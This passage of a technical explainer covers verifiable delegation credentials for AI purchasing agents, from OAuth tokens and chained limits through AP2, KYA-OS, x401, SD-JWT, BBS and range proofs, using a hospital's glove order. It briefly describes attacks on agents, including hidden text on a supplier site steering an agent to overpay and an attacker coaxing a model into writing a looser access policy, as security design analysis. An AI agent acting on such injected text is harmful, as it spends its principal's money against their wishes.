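The `maxPerOrder` limit applies to each order separately, so it doesn't cap the total. The `furtherSteps` field sets how many more times agents may pass the permission on. With a value of 2, the purchasing agent may delegate to a second agent, which may delegate to a third. A value of 0 would rule out any delegation. The wholesaler can read the €50,000 limit in this version, and a later section explains how to hide it.

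### Building on existing logins

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues propose creating such permissions with the login systems that companies already run. They start with OAuth, which an airline can use, for example, to let a traveller's online calendar read her itinerary without her password. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an ID token, in which an identity provider such as Google states who has logged in.

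The proposal uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It contains at least an identifier, and can also include documentation or known limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains hashes of the other two tokens, the scope of the permission and an expiry date. It can also contain an address for checking revocation or for logging what the agent does.

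A procurement manager would log in to the hospital's identity provider, register the purchasing agent there and sign the delegation token. The wholesaler would check the first two tokens with the identity provider, compare their hashes with those in the delegation token, and read the scope. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the manager's permission to a different agent.

This approach can use well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens, but the identity provider takes part in the checks, so it can track which suppliers the agent deals with. The ID token may also reveal which employee set up the agent, unless the provider gives each supplier a different pseudonym. South and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable credentials could do the same job with fewer sign-ins and more privacy, and suggest combining the two systems. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya,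 2025) proposes a similar extension with standard fields for chains of delegation.

### From plain language to enforceable limits

The manager would probably rather write "buy what the surgical wards need, but nothing extravagant" than fill in product codes. A language model can usually follow such an instruction, but the wholesaler's software can't check an order against it. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what the agent may try to do, from resource scoping, which limits the files, tools and accounts it can use. They recommend enforcing the resource limits with ordinary software and treating instructions about the task as guidance. Then, even if an attacker tricks the model, the model can't open a file that the software blocks.

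In one example, a user asks to give an agent access to the directories about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial folders. A language model turns the request into a formal policy that lists the project's directories and blocks a folder called "financials2023". The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Software can then enforce the policy without interpreting natural language.

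The model can mistranslate the request, and the user may not notice. An attacker who can influence the text that the model reads might also get it to write a more permissive policy. Policies can also go out of date. A policy that only blocks "financials2023" won't cover a "financials2024" created next month, so it is safer to list what the agent may open and refuse everything else. The paper leaves measuring how reliably language models translate such requests to future work.

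The policy can require a person's approval for unclear cases. The hospital could let the agent place routine orders on its own and send unusual ones to the manager. If the agent sends her too many, she may start approving them without reading them.

### A chain of three

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a sub-agent to buy surgical gloves and signs a second delegation credential for it. The sub-agent then orders €12,000 worth of gloves.

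| Document | Signed by | Given to | Goods | Limit or price | Valid until | Further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential 1 | Hospital | Purchasing agent | Medical supplies | €50,000 per order | 31 December | 2 |
| Credential 2 | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent | Surgical gloves | €15,000 per order | 31 October | 1 |
| Order | Sub-agent | Wholesaler | Surgical gloves | €12,000 | | |

The agent's DID document in the previous section listed no key for signing claims about others, so the hospital must add one before its agent can delegate. An attacker who takes over the purchasing agent could then also authorise other agents, but only within the purchasing agent's own limits.

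These limits hold because each step may narrow the permission but never widen it. If P₁ is the set of orders that the first credential allows and P₂ the set that the second allows, then P₂ must be a subset of P₁. Every order that the sub-agent may place is therefore one that the hospital has allowed its purchasing agent to place, and the same holds for longer chains. The wholesaler's software checks the chain as follows:

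1. Confirm that the first credential comes from the hospital and that the hospital is entitled to grant this permission.
2. Check the signature, dates and revocation status of every credential.
3. Confirm that the signer of each later credential is the agent that received the one before. Here the purchasing agent received credential 1 and signed credential 2.
4. Compare each credential with the one before, and reject the chain if any field is wider. Gloves are medical supplies, €15,000 is less than €50,000, 31 October is before 31 December, and 1 further step is fewer than 2.
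5. Confirm that the sub-agent signed the order and the wholesaler's fresh challenge.
6. Compare the order with the last credential. It is for gloves, and €12,000 is less than €15,000.

All six checks succeed, so the wholesaler can accept the order.

Now suppose the sub-agent passes its permission to a price-comparison agent and, through an error or an attack, writes a limit of €40,000 into the third credential. The comparison agent orders gloves for €18,000. All the signatures are genuine, and €18,000 is within both the comparison agent's limit and the hospital's. But the chain fails the fourth check, because the sub-agent could pass on a limit of at most €15,000. A wholesaler that compared the order with only the first and last credentials would have shipped the goods.

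The wholesaler could instead ignore the overly wide limit and check the order against every credential in the chain. It would still refuse an order for €18,000 but accept one for €12,000. Rejecting the whole chain seems better, because a sub-agent that writes such a credential is faulty or hijacked, and the hospital should find out.

Each credential in the chain should also contain a hash of the one before it, so that nobody can mix credentials from separate delegations. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft that Sweeney submitted for discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how someone can combine OAuth tokens from two delegations and obtain a properly signed token for a chain that never existed. For example, the hospital might give its agent one permission to buy for the wards and another to buy with a research grant. Without the hash, the sub-agent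 could present its ward credential together with the research permission and charge the gloves to the grant.

If the wholesaler ships the €18,000 order anyway, the hospital may have to pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by acts that an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need to rely on appearances, although they note that the doctrine's application to AI agents is uncertain. A wholesaler that received the chain and ignored a failed check would presumably find it hard to argue that it had been misled.

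### Should agents be able to delegate?

The hospital could prevent delegation chains by setting `furtherSteps` to 0. But *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues that banning delegation makes systems less secure. An agent that needs help but can't delegate may share its private key, which lets the helper do everything the key allows, or forward the helper's requests as its own. Either way, the records no longer show who acted. If each helper has its own credential, the hospital can revoke one helper's permission and leave the others in place.

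This is a good argument against relying on a ban, but a wholesaler may still have good reason to reject long chains, since each additional agent is another place where a key can leak. Allowing a few steps seems a sensible compromise. The draft also points out that the chain has to begin with a person or an organisation, because an agent may exist for only a few seconds and so can't be held responsible for what it does.

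### AP2, KYA-OS and x401

Companies and standards groups offered several designs for such permissions in 2026. The three below have different purposes, and only KYA-OS is meant for chains of agents.

| Design | What is signed, and by whom | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | The user or the agent's provider signs limits on a purchase; the merchant signs the exact checkout; the agent signs its acceptance | The merchant learns that the goods and seller fit the limits, and the payment provider learns that the payment does |
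| KYA-OS, version 1.0.0 | The delegating party, or a service that vouches for it, signs the delegation; the agent signs a record of each use of a tool | Who is responsible, which agents are in the chain and what each may do |
| x401, draft 0.2.0 | The verifier usually signs its request for proof; outside issuers sign the credentials that the agent sends back | The facts it requested, which may or may not include a delegation |

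Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its signed permissions mandates. An open mandate contains the limits that the user sets in advance, and a closed mandate authorises one exact purchase. These replace the Intent and Cart Mandates of the first version, which some descriptions still use. If the hospital used AP2, its glove order would go like this:

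1. The procurement manager approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls. The software behind it signs an open checkout mandate, with the permitted goods and sellers, and an open payment mandate, with the budget. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the wholesaler signs the exact items and prices.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of what the wholesaler signed.
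4. The payment provider checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
5. The wholesaler checks the checkout mandates, has the payment processed and returns a signed receipt.

The goods in the basket must match the mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a mandate for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both a red pair and a blue pair of shoes fails, and so does one with no socks. A seller therefore can't add an item that nobody requested.

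Using two mandates could help keep the hospital's budget private, because the budget is in the mandate that the payment provider checks. But in the documentation's example, the agent gives the merchant a token that contains the payment mandates. The wholesaler, as the merchant, could therefore learn the budget unless something prevents it from reading the token.

AP2 fits the hospital's standing permission less well. An agent may not use an open mandate for a second purchase, so the manager would have to approve a new one for each order. Version 0.2 also does not cover delegation from one agent to another, so the sub-agent could not take part.

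KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) fits the glove order better. The identity-verification company Vouched developed it as MCP-I, an addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Vouched donated it to DIF in March 2026, and DIF announced the new name in April in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). It uses DIDs and verifiable credentials. Vouched describes delegation chains that run from a person through one or more agents to a tool, with limits that tighten at every step.

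KYA-OS has three levels of compliance, and revocation begins only at the second. The wholesaler would need to know which level the hospital's software meets, because at the first level it might not be able to learn that the hospital had withdrawn a permission. Vouched also wants the receiver to check the whole chain without contacting the issuer. The receiver can check the signatures this way, but it still needs a recent revocation list.

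Buchner and Agarwal's *x401* describes how a server, such as the wholesaler's, can use the headers of ordinary web messages to state what proof it needs. When the agent requests a page, the server replies with a list of the credentials it requires and the issuers it accepts. In the paper's example, a bank asks for a customer credential with one of two assurance levels. The agent passes the request unchanged to a wallet, which produces the proof. The agent then repeats its original request with the proof attached.

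The wallet's proof is tied to the server that requested it, or to the website where the wallet was used, but not to the agent. Under the draft, proof of the agent's identity and delegation is optional. In *Introducing x401*, Buchner (2026) makes the broader claim that the user signs a mandate listing the permitted actions, spending, services and duration, and that the server learns that the order is within those limits. A server can learn this only if it requests and checks the mandate, which the draft doesn't require. A wholesaler that asked only for proof that a verified person was involved would learn nothing about the €15,000 limit.

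There is little evidence that anyone uses these designs on a large scale. AP2 has code samples and at least one commercial product, which Dock advertises in *Truvera Enables AP2 Mandate Issuance*. Vouched cites nearly 10,000 visitors to KYA-OS's web resources, and DIF mentions early demonstrations of purchases. Proof, the company behind x401, offers what it calls the first live implementation, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Proof's sales page, *Verified identity for every AI agent*, mentions a network of more than 8,000 organisations that accept its identities, but not how many use x401. None of these sources gives a number of real transactions.

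Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed standard could verify delegation over several steps. KYA-OS 1.0.0 came out later, but web visits and demonstrations don't show that this has changed. For now, the hospital and its wholesaler would probably have to agree on their own fields, perhaps with KYA-OS as a model.

### Where a valid chain fails

A permission can be so broad that checking it is pointless. Sweeney's draft contrasts the right to "access Google Drive" with the right to read one file in one folder until a certain time. OAuth scopes are short labels that are often as broad as the first. Bucci and colleagues describe a cautious user who gives an agent very little access, approves its requests one by one, gets tired of the interruptions and finally grants it almost everything. Every later check then succeeds, even if the agent is about to empty the user's bank account.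 Granting only what the task needs is hard because a language model works out how to do the task as it goes along.

Limits on single orders have a similar weakness. Ten orders of €12,000 are each within the €15,000 limit but total €120,000. The agent could also create ten sub-agents, each with a valid credential. The hospital can add a monthly limit, but a wholesaler that sees only its own orders can't tell how much the agent has spent elsewhere. A party that sees all the orders, such as the hospital's payment system, has to track the total. AP2 forbids agents to reuse a mandate unless they have received a rejection, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore the rule. The payment provider is better placed to catch the second use.

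Revocation has to reach the whole chain. If the hospital revokes credential 1 at 10:05, the sub-agent's credential 2 still has a valid signature and its own entry in a revocation list. A wholesaler that checks only credential 2 will accept the sub-agent's orders until the end of October. A wholesaler that checks both may still miss the revocation if it relies on a list it downloaded at 10:00. *ACAP* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that revoking one credential automatically revoke all those below it. Short lifetimes also help. For example, the open mandate in AP2's documentation expires after one hour.

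The harm from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the chain. A thief with the sub-agent's key can order gloves for up to €15,000 at a time, delivered only to the hospital. A thief with the purchasing agent's key can buy any medical supplies for up to €50,000 per order and authorise new sub-agents. The hospital's own key has no limit, so the hospital should keep it offline or in special hardware and use it only to sign a few credentials.

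None of these measures prevents an agent from doing something that is permitted but unwanted. Hidden text on a supplier's website might cause the sub-agent to pay €12,000 for gloves that usually cost €7,000. The order would pass all six checks, because the hospital allowed its agent to buy gloves at that price.

An attacker can also exploit an agent that uses its own permission to carry out someone else's request. This is known as the confused deputy problem. Bucci and colleagues give the example of a program that compiles source code. A user who may only read a billing log names that log as the output file, and the program, which has permission to write there, overwrites it. Similarly, a ward assistant who may spend €500 could ask the purchasing agent for €12,000 worth of gloves, and the agent might order them with its own credential. To prevent this, the agent has to check the assistant's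 permission and use it instead of its own.

A delegation credential shows what the hospital allowed the agent to do, but evidence of what the agent did has to come from other records. AP2's receipts show whether the wholesaler accepted or refused an order, and KYA-OS has a format for a signed record that links a tool request to the tool's response. These records are useful in a dispute over the €12,000, but they don't prove that the gloves arrived. A receipt from one wholesaler also doesn't show what the agent ordered from others.

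## Showing only part of a credential

The hospital's delegation credential contains more than the wholesaler needs to see, but the agent can't delete the extra claims. An ordinary signature covers a hash of the whole credential, so the agent's wallet has to show every claim or none. If it removes the €50,000 limit, for example, the hash changes and the signature no longer verifies.

The hospital could sign a separate credential for each claim, but the agent could then combine claims that the hospital never meant to go together. A better approach is selective disclosure, which hides some of a credential's claims while keeping its signature checkable. It can be done with salted hashes, a type of signature called BBS, or a zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary signature.

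### Salted hashes

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the simplest method, SD-JWT. The issuer signs a list of hashes instead of the claims, and the holder reveals only the claims it chooses. Suppose the hospital's credential has five claims, and the wholesaler needs to see two of them. The salts and hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Claim | Value | Salt | Hash | Shown to the wholesaler |
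|---|---|---|---|---|
| goods | medical supplies | mK2x... | 9fQe... | Yes |
| deliverTo | main hospital | 7sPd... | bR5j... | Yes |
| maxPerOrder | 50000 EUR | Yt0a... | 3nVt... | No |
| costCentre | surgery 4471 | q4Wz... | xA0h... | No |
| registeredBy | M. Keller | E9uL... | Lw8c... | No |

1. The hospital generates a random number, called a salt, for each claim.
2. It puts each claim's salt, name and value into a short text called a disclosure, and hashes the text.
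3. It sorts the five hashes, so that their order reveals nothing, and signs a credential that contains them in place of the claims.
4. It sends the agent's wallet the signed credential and all five disclosures.
5. The wallet sends the wholesaler the signed credential and the disclosures for `goods` and `deliverTo`. It also uses the agent's key to sign a hash of this package, together with the wholesaler's challenge and name.
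6. The wholesaler checks both signatures, hashes the two disclosures and looks for the results in the signed list. It ignores the three hashes that it can't match.

The signed part looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://hospital.example",
  "exp": 1798761599,
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": ["3nVt...", "9fQe...", "Lw8c...", "bR5j...", "xA0h..."],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" }
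}
```

If the agent changes "medical supplies" to "laboratory equipment", the new hash isn't in the list, and the wholesaler has to reject the whole presentation.

Like the random number in a commitment, the salt prevents the wholesaler from finding the limit by hashing every round amount. The recommended salt has at least 128 random bits, and each claim needs its own. If all five claims shared a salt, the wallet would reveal it with the first claim, and the wholesaler could start guessing the other claims.

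The agent's signature in step 5 is optional in SD-JWT, but the wholesaler should require it. Otherwise anyone who obtained a copy of the credential could present it. Fett and colleagues warn verifiers to decide in advance whether they require this signature, because an attacker could remove it and the verifier might accept the credential anyway.

Hiding a claim can also make an agent appear to have more authority than it does. If the hospital added the claim "no controlled drugs" and let the wallet hide it, the wholesaler might see only the permission to buy medical supplies. Under the standard, issuers therefore must not make claims hideable, such as the expiry date, if a verifier needs them to judge whether the credential is valid. Verifiers must also reject a credential that lacks a claim they need.

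The spending limit is a claim of this kind. A wholesaler that can't see the limit doesn't know whether €12,000 is within it, or whether a sub-agent's €15,000 limit is lower than the limit above it in the chain. The wholesaler should accept a hidden limit only with a proof about its value, which the next section explains.

### What the hashes still reveal

Two suppliers that receive this credential get the same signature, five hashes and public key, even if the agent shows them different claims or none at all. If they compare records, they will know they dealt with the same agent.

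The hospital can prevent this by issuing a batch of credentials with the same claims but different salts and keys, and using each with only one supplier. With 300 suppliers, it would need 300 credentials. It must also round their dates, because an issue time recorded to the second could link them. It must leave out the agent's DID and give each credential its own unpredictable position in the revocation list.

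Batches don't hide anything from the issuer, which has seen every signature. If a supplier passes a credential back, the issuer can tell whose it is. This doesn't matter when the hospital issues credentials to its own agent. But if an outside auditor certified the agent, suppliers that cooperated with the auditor could reveal that the agent uses them. Fett and colleagues say that no method based on salted hashes can prevent this.

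The number of hashes can also reveal information. If only agents with permission to buy controlled drugs had a sixth claim, a supplier could recognise them by counting the hashes. The issuer can add decoys, which are random hashes that don't belong to any claim, so that every credential has the same number of hashes.

### BBS signatures

A BBS signature lets the holder prove that it has a signature without showing the signature. The scheme is named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who published the original version in 2004. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) describes the version now being prepared for publication.

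The issuer turns each claim into a number and combines all the claims into one value:

B = g · h₁^m₁ · h₂^m₂ · … · h₅^m₅

Here m₁ to m₅ are the claims, and g and h₁ to h₅ are fixed public bases. The formula resembles a Pedersen commitment to five values at once. The issuer then picks a number e and uses its private key x to compute A = B^(1/(x+e)), so that raising A to the power x + e gives B again. The signature consists of A and e, and its length doesn't depend on the number of claims.

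The wallet disguises A with a new random number for each presentation, because suppliers that received the same A could link the presentations. The small numbers from the Schnorr example show how this works, with results modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11. Let x = 3, e = 2 and B = 16. Then A = 8, because x + e = 5 and 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23.

For the first supplier, the wallet picks r = 4 and computes two values:

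- Ā = Aʳ = 8⁴, which leaves 2.
- B̄ = Bʳ · Ā⁻ᵉ = 9 · 6 = 54, which leaves 8.

The second value is the first raised to the power of the issuer's private key, which is 3. This always holds, because the factor Ā⁻ᵉ cancels the e in the exponent and leaves B̄ = Āˣ. For the second supplier, the wallet picks r = 7 and gets 12 and 3, and 12³ again leaves a remainder of 3.

The suppliers have now seen the pairs (2, 8) and (12, 3). Any credential from this issuer could have produced either pair, since the first number is random and the second is always its cube. Even if the suppliers and the issuer work together, they can't tell from the pairs whether both came from the same credential.

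A supplier doesn't know the private key, so it can't cube the number. Real BBS signatures use elliptic curves that have a function called a pairing, which lets the supplier check the relation using only the issuer's public key.

The pair alone isn't enough, because someone who had seen (2, 8) could square both numbers and present (4, 18), which passes the same check. So the wallet adds a proof, similar to Schnorr's, that it knows the hidden claims, the random number and e, and that these values fit the pair when combined with the claims it has shown. The proof also covers the supplier's challenge, so nobody can reuse the proof.

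The full scheme uses a second random number and a third curve point. A proof consists of three points and four numbers, plus one number for each hidden claim. On the curve that the draft uses, a point takes 48 bytes and a number takes 32. For the hospital's credential, with three claims hidden, the proof takes 3·48 + 7·32 = 368 bytes.

### Why BBS is not yet in wide use

The specification is unfinished. Looker and colleagues published revision 10 in January 2026 through the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research group that works alongside the IETF. The IRTF record lists an expiry date of July 2026 and no RFC number, which a finished document would have. W3C has its own format for BBS credentials. Bernstein and colleagues describe it as technically complete but waiting for the underlying scheme, and in May 2025 they expected it to become a standard soon.

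Hardware is another obstacle. Phones keep important keys in a secure chip that signs on request but never releases the keys. These chips typically support ECDSA, a common type of signature, but not BBS. According to Biometric Update's *Google researchers build zero knowledge proof scheme with mdocs*, using a scheme like BBS for credentials tied to a device would require updating every device's secure chip and operating system.

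The hospital can install any software on the server that runs its agent. But if the server's key-protection hardware supports only ordinary signatures, the agent would have to keep the BBS credential in software, and a thief who copied the credential could use it elsewhere.

*BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a way around this. The issuer splits the device's ordinary ECDSA public key into four numbers and includes them among the signed claims. At each presentation, the device signs with its usual key, and the wallet proves that the signature matches the hidden key in the credential. The proposal is a first draft by one author, so it doesn't yet solve the problem in practice.

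An attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate the issuer's private key from its public key and forge BBS credentials. The attacker still could not uncover the claims hidden in old proofs, because BBS hides them regardless of the attacker's computing power. The hospital's limit would therefore stay private, but the wholesaler could no longer trust new credentials.

ECDSA has the same weakness, but an SD-JWT issuer can switch to a quantum-resistant signature without changing the rest of the format. Replacing BBS is harder, because the new signature would also have to support short zero-knowledge proofs. Participants in a July 2025 W3C Credentials Community Group call (2025) discussed how difficult this is with lattices, the mathematics behind many quantum-resistant schemes.

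### A proof about an ordinary signature

Longfellow, a system from Google, leaves the issuer's signature as it is. The wallet proves in zero knowledge that it has a credential with a valid ECDSA signature from the issuer, and that the credential contains the claims the wallet shows. The supplier sees neither the signature nor the salted hashes, so it can't use them to link presentations.

To produce such a proof, the wallet's software expresses the signature check as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. Frigo and shelat (2024), who designed the system, explain in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* why this used to be slow. Many proof systems rely on a fast method for multiplying polynomials that doesn't work well with the numbers used in the most common form of ECDSA. Longfellow avoids the problem by combining two techniques, called sumcheck and Ligero. Creating a proof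 takes three steps:

1. The wallet arranges its secret values in a table, adds redundant values to each row and commits to the columns with hashes. Because of the redundancy, a false value in one place affects many columns.
2. Sumcheck reduces the claim that every step of the circuit is correct to a few equations at random points.
3. Ligero tests whether the committed values satisfy those equations. The wallet opens a few randomly chosen columns, and extra random values in the table ensure that these reveal nothing about the secrets.

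Frigo and shelat report that a proof for a single ECDSA signature takes 60 milliseconds, and that a complete presentation of an mdoc, the format used for mobile driving licences, takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone. *Crescent Longfellow Showdown* (2025), an article on eid-privacy, a website about private electronic identity, gives their times on a Pixel 6 phone as 1.17 seconds to create the proof and 0.68 seconds to check it. The website's *Longfellow* page gives the proof's size as about 300 kilobytes, which is roughly 800 times the size of the BBS proof for the hospital's credential.

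Frigo and shelat (2025), in *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, assume that the verifier is a large website and the prover a small device. They accept a longer proof to keep the wallet's code and data to 1 megabyte and its memory use below half a gigabyte. They also rule out proof systems with a trusted setup, in which somebody has to generate secret parameters and then destroy them, because the parties would struggle to agree on who should do it.

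Crescent, a rival scheme, does more of its work in advance. The preparation for one mobile driving licence took 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes on a workstation, according to eid-privacy. The wallet does this only once per credential, but a hospital that replaced its agents' credentials every few hours would have to repeat the preparation each time.

Google has released Longfellow's code, and Longfellow's designers discussed integrating the proofs into Google Wallet on the podcast Zero Knowledge. That deployment is for people's identity documents, not for agents. To use the same approach, the hospital would have to issue a new credential with an ECDSA signature, because the one shown earlier uses EdDSA. According to eid-privacy, the proof resists quantum attack, but this wouldn't help the wholesaler much, because an attacker who could forge the ECDSA signature could create a valid proof about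 the forged credential.

| Method | What stays hidden | Who can link two presentations | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT | Names and values of the claims not shown | Suppliers that compare records, and the issuer if they help it; batches stop only the suppliers | A few hashes and two signature checks | IETF standard since November 2025 |
| BBS | Values of the claims not shown, and the signature | Nobody, from the proof alone | 368-byte proof for the hospital's credential | Draft specification, with little hardware support |
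| Longfellow | Claims not shown, the signature and the hashes | Nobody, from the proof alone | About 300 kilobytes and 1.2 seconds on a phone | Open-source code, with Google Wallet as the main deployment |

SD-JWT is the sensible choice for the €12,000 order. The wholesaler has to know who will pay and where to send the goods, so the hospital gains almost nothing from an unlinkable proof.

### How anonymous an agent can be

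Unlinkability is more useful before the hospital orders anything. Its agent might ask six suppliers for a price on gloves, and if the suppliers compared these requests, they could work out how urgently the hospital needs gloves. An unlinkable proof helps only if many other agents could have made the same presentation. This group of agents, called the anonymity set, may be small for the hospital's agent.

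The choice of issuer matters most. A proof made from the hospital's own credential can be verified only with the hospital's public key, so every supplier knows that the enquiry came from one of the hospital's dozen agents. To hide which hospital it works for, the agent needs a credential from an issuer with many similar customers. Suppose a purchasing association gives one to an agent at each of its 400 member hospitals. An agent that shows only its membership could be any of the 400. If it also shows its region, and there are ten regions of equal size, it is one of 40. Showing which of four size classes its hospital belongs to leaves 10, and showing a software version that a tenth of members use leaves 1.

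Widely used anonymous credentials avoid this problem by containing very little information. The primer *Anonymous credentials* describes Privacy Pass as the most widely deployed standard of this kind. Cloudflare helped develop it so that web users could skip the puzzles that tell people from bots. A basic Privacy Pass token shows little more than that an issuer approved the client. That may be enough for reading a web page, but a purchasing agent usually has to prove more.

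A unique revocation number or an expiry time recorded to the second in the credential can also undo the protection, because either one identifies the agent as reliably as a name. Looker and colleagues suggest that the holder could keep the revocation number hidden and prove that it isn't on the list of revoked ones. In Bormann's approach, the wallet also hides the expiry time and proves that it lies in the future.

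None of this hides how the agent connects and behaves. Looker and colleagues warn that a network address can link presentations even when the proofs don't. This is probably worse for agents than for people, because an agent on a hospital server may use the same address for years. It may also ask for prices at two o'clock every Monday morning, or begin each enquiry with the same sentence because its instructions haven't changed. A shared relay would hide the address, random delays would disguise the schedule, and a standard form would reveal less than free text. But the agents would all have to use the same relay and form, because an agent that used them alone would stand out.

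### When an operator wants to be recognised

Often the hospital will want suppliers to recognise its agent. A wholesaler that can't connect today's order with last year's paid invoices has no reason to offer credit or a volume discount. It also can't spot a sudden change in an agent's orders that might indicate a theft, or block one faulty agent without blocking everyone with the same credential. An agent with a bad record could return without being recognised.

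Kalos and Bernstein (2026) propose a compromise in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, in which the agent has a different pseudonym for each supplier. The wallet holds a secret number s, and each supplier has a public label. To compute the pseudonym, the wallet turns the label into a group element and raises it to the power s. One supplier always sees the same pseudonym, but suppliers with different labels can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same agent. The wallet also proves that s is the number in its credential, so it can't invent a new pseudonym after a bad order. The issuer contributes a random part of s but never learns the whole number, so it can't track the agent by its pseudonyms.

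An agent can therefore use a pseudonym to build a reputation with one supplier without revealing its dealings with the others. But an operator with ten credentials has ten secrets and could start again under a new pseudonym nine times, so the issuer has to limit how many credentials it gives each operator.

Kalos and Bernstein also describe an invented case in which a company buys hazardous chemicals from several vendors, using a different pseudonym with each so that they can't coordinate prices or work out its formulas. The vendors report every sale to a monitor, and the company gives the monitor its secret number so that the monitor can add up the purchases. If a hospital used the same arrangement to buy controlled drugs, a monitor could catch an agent that stays within its limit at each supplier but exceeds it in total. The monitor would also see everything the hospital bought with that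 credential, so the hospital would have to trust the monitor with the information it hides from its suppliers.

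## Proving a fact about private data

Selective disclosure lets the agent's wallet show a claim or hide it, but neither option works for the spending limit. The wholesaler needs to know that the limit is at least €12,000, and the hospital doesn't want to reveal more than that. A predicate proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden value meets a condition like this one. The same method can show that a person is over eighteen without revealing a date of birth.

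### Subtracting the order from a hidden limit

The proof starts with the Pedersen commitment gᵛ·hʳ from the first section. On an elliptic curve, cryptographers write it as a sum:

C = vG + rH

Here v is the hidden value, r is the random number, and the public points G and H take the place of g and h. Designers can compute H from a hash of G so that nobody knows which multiple of G equals H. Maxwell does this in *Confidential Transactions*, his scheme for hiding the amounts in Bitcoin-style payments.

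For the €12,000 order, the procedure has five steps:

1. When the hospital issues the agent's credential, it picks a random r and computes C = 50,000·G + r·H. It puts C into the credential in place of the limit, signs the credential, and gives the agent's wallet the limit and r.
2. The agent sends the wholesaler the credential and the order.
3. The wholesaler computes D = C − 12,000·G. This equals 38,000·G + r·H, so D is a commitment to the €38,000 left under the limit.
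4. The wallet proves that the number in D is at least 0 and less than 2³², which is about 4.29 billion.
5. The wholesaler checks the hospital's signature on the credential, and checks the proof against the D that it computed itself.

The signature matters because anyone can commit to any number. Without it, a hijacked agent could commit to a made-up limit of €1 million and produce a valid proof that this limit covers the order.

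Subtraction can also compare limits along a delegation chain. Suppose C₁ hides the hospital's limit of €50,000, and the purchasing agent hides the sub-agent's limit of €15,000 in C₂. Then C₁ − C₂ is a commitment to 35,000. The purchasing agent knows both random numbers, so it can attach a proof to the sub-agent's credential that this difference isn't negative. The wholesaler can then confirm that the second limit is no higher than the first without learning either one. The sub-agent only has to prove that its own limit covers the order, meaning that the remaining €3,000, which also stays hidden, isn't negative.

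### Why the proof needs a range

Arithmetic on commitments wraps round, so every negative number is equivalent to a positive one. In the small group from the Schnorr example, exponents wrap at 11. If the limit is 5 and the order is 8, the remainder is −3, which is the same as 8 in this arithmetic. In Maxwell's example, someone spends two coins worth 1 each and creates two outputs, one worth −5 and one worth 7. The sums balance, since (1 + 1) − (−5 + 7) = 0, and the spender throws away the −5 and keeps the 7.

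A range proof prevents this if the range is small enough. Suppose limits and orders in the small group can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the remainder has to be one of these numbers too. Overspending then leaves −1, −2 or −3, which wrap to 10, 9 and 8, so the proof fails. A range from 0 to 7 would be too wide, because a limit of 3 and an order of 7 would leave −4, which wraps to 7 and passes. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) gives the general rule that the range has to be considerably smaller than the group but large enough for every valid amount.

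An order for €60,000 would leave −10,000, which on a real curve wraps to a number with more than 70 digits, far above 2³².

The wholesaler and the hospital should agree on the range in advance. If the wallet used the shortest range that fitted, the wholesaler would learn from a 16-bit proof that less than €65,536 remained under the limit.

### How a range proof works

The simplest method splits the number into binary digits:

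38,000 = 32,768 + 4,096 + 1,024 + 64 + 32 + 16

The wallet makes 32 commitments, one for each power of two from 1 to 2³¹. Each contains either 0 or its power of two, and the wallet picks the random numbers so that all 32 commitments add up to D. The wholesaler checks this sum. It also needs proof that each commitment contains one of its two permitted values, which ensures that the total is from 0 to 2³² − 1.

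For example, if the commitment for 16 contains 0, it equals r·H, which has the form of a public key with r as the private key, so the wallet can use Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knows r. If the commitment contains 16, subtracting 16·G leaves r·H again. The wallet mustn't reveal which case applies, so it gives a Schnorr proof for both. It creates one proof honestly and fabricates the other by working backwards, as the wholesaler could in the first section. A hash fixes the sum of the two challenges, so the wallet can choose only one of them freely. At least one proof therefore has to be real, but the wholesaler can't tell which one.

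A proof of this kind gets longer with every digit. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) makes it much shorter by proving one equation about the whole list of digits and halving the list in each round. A list of 32 digits takes five rounds, each of which adds two curve points to the proof. Nine further elements bring the total to 19, and at 32 bytes each the proof takes 608 bytes. Maxwell's optimised version of the digit-by-digit method needed 2,564 bytes, but it already allowed more than 1,300 checks per second, so the main gain from Bulletproofs is in size.

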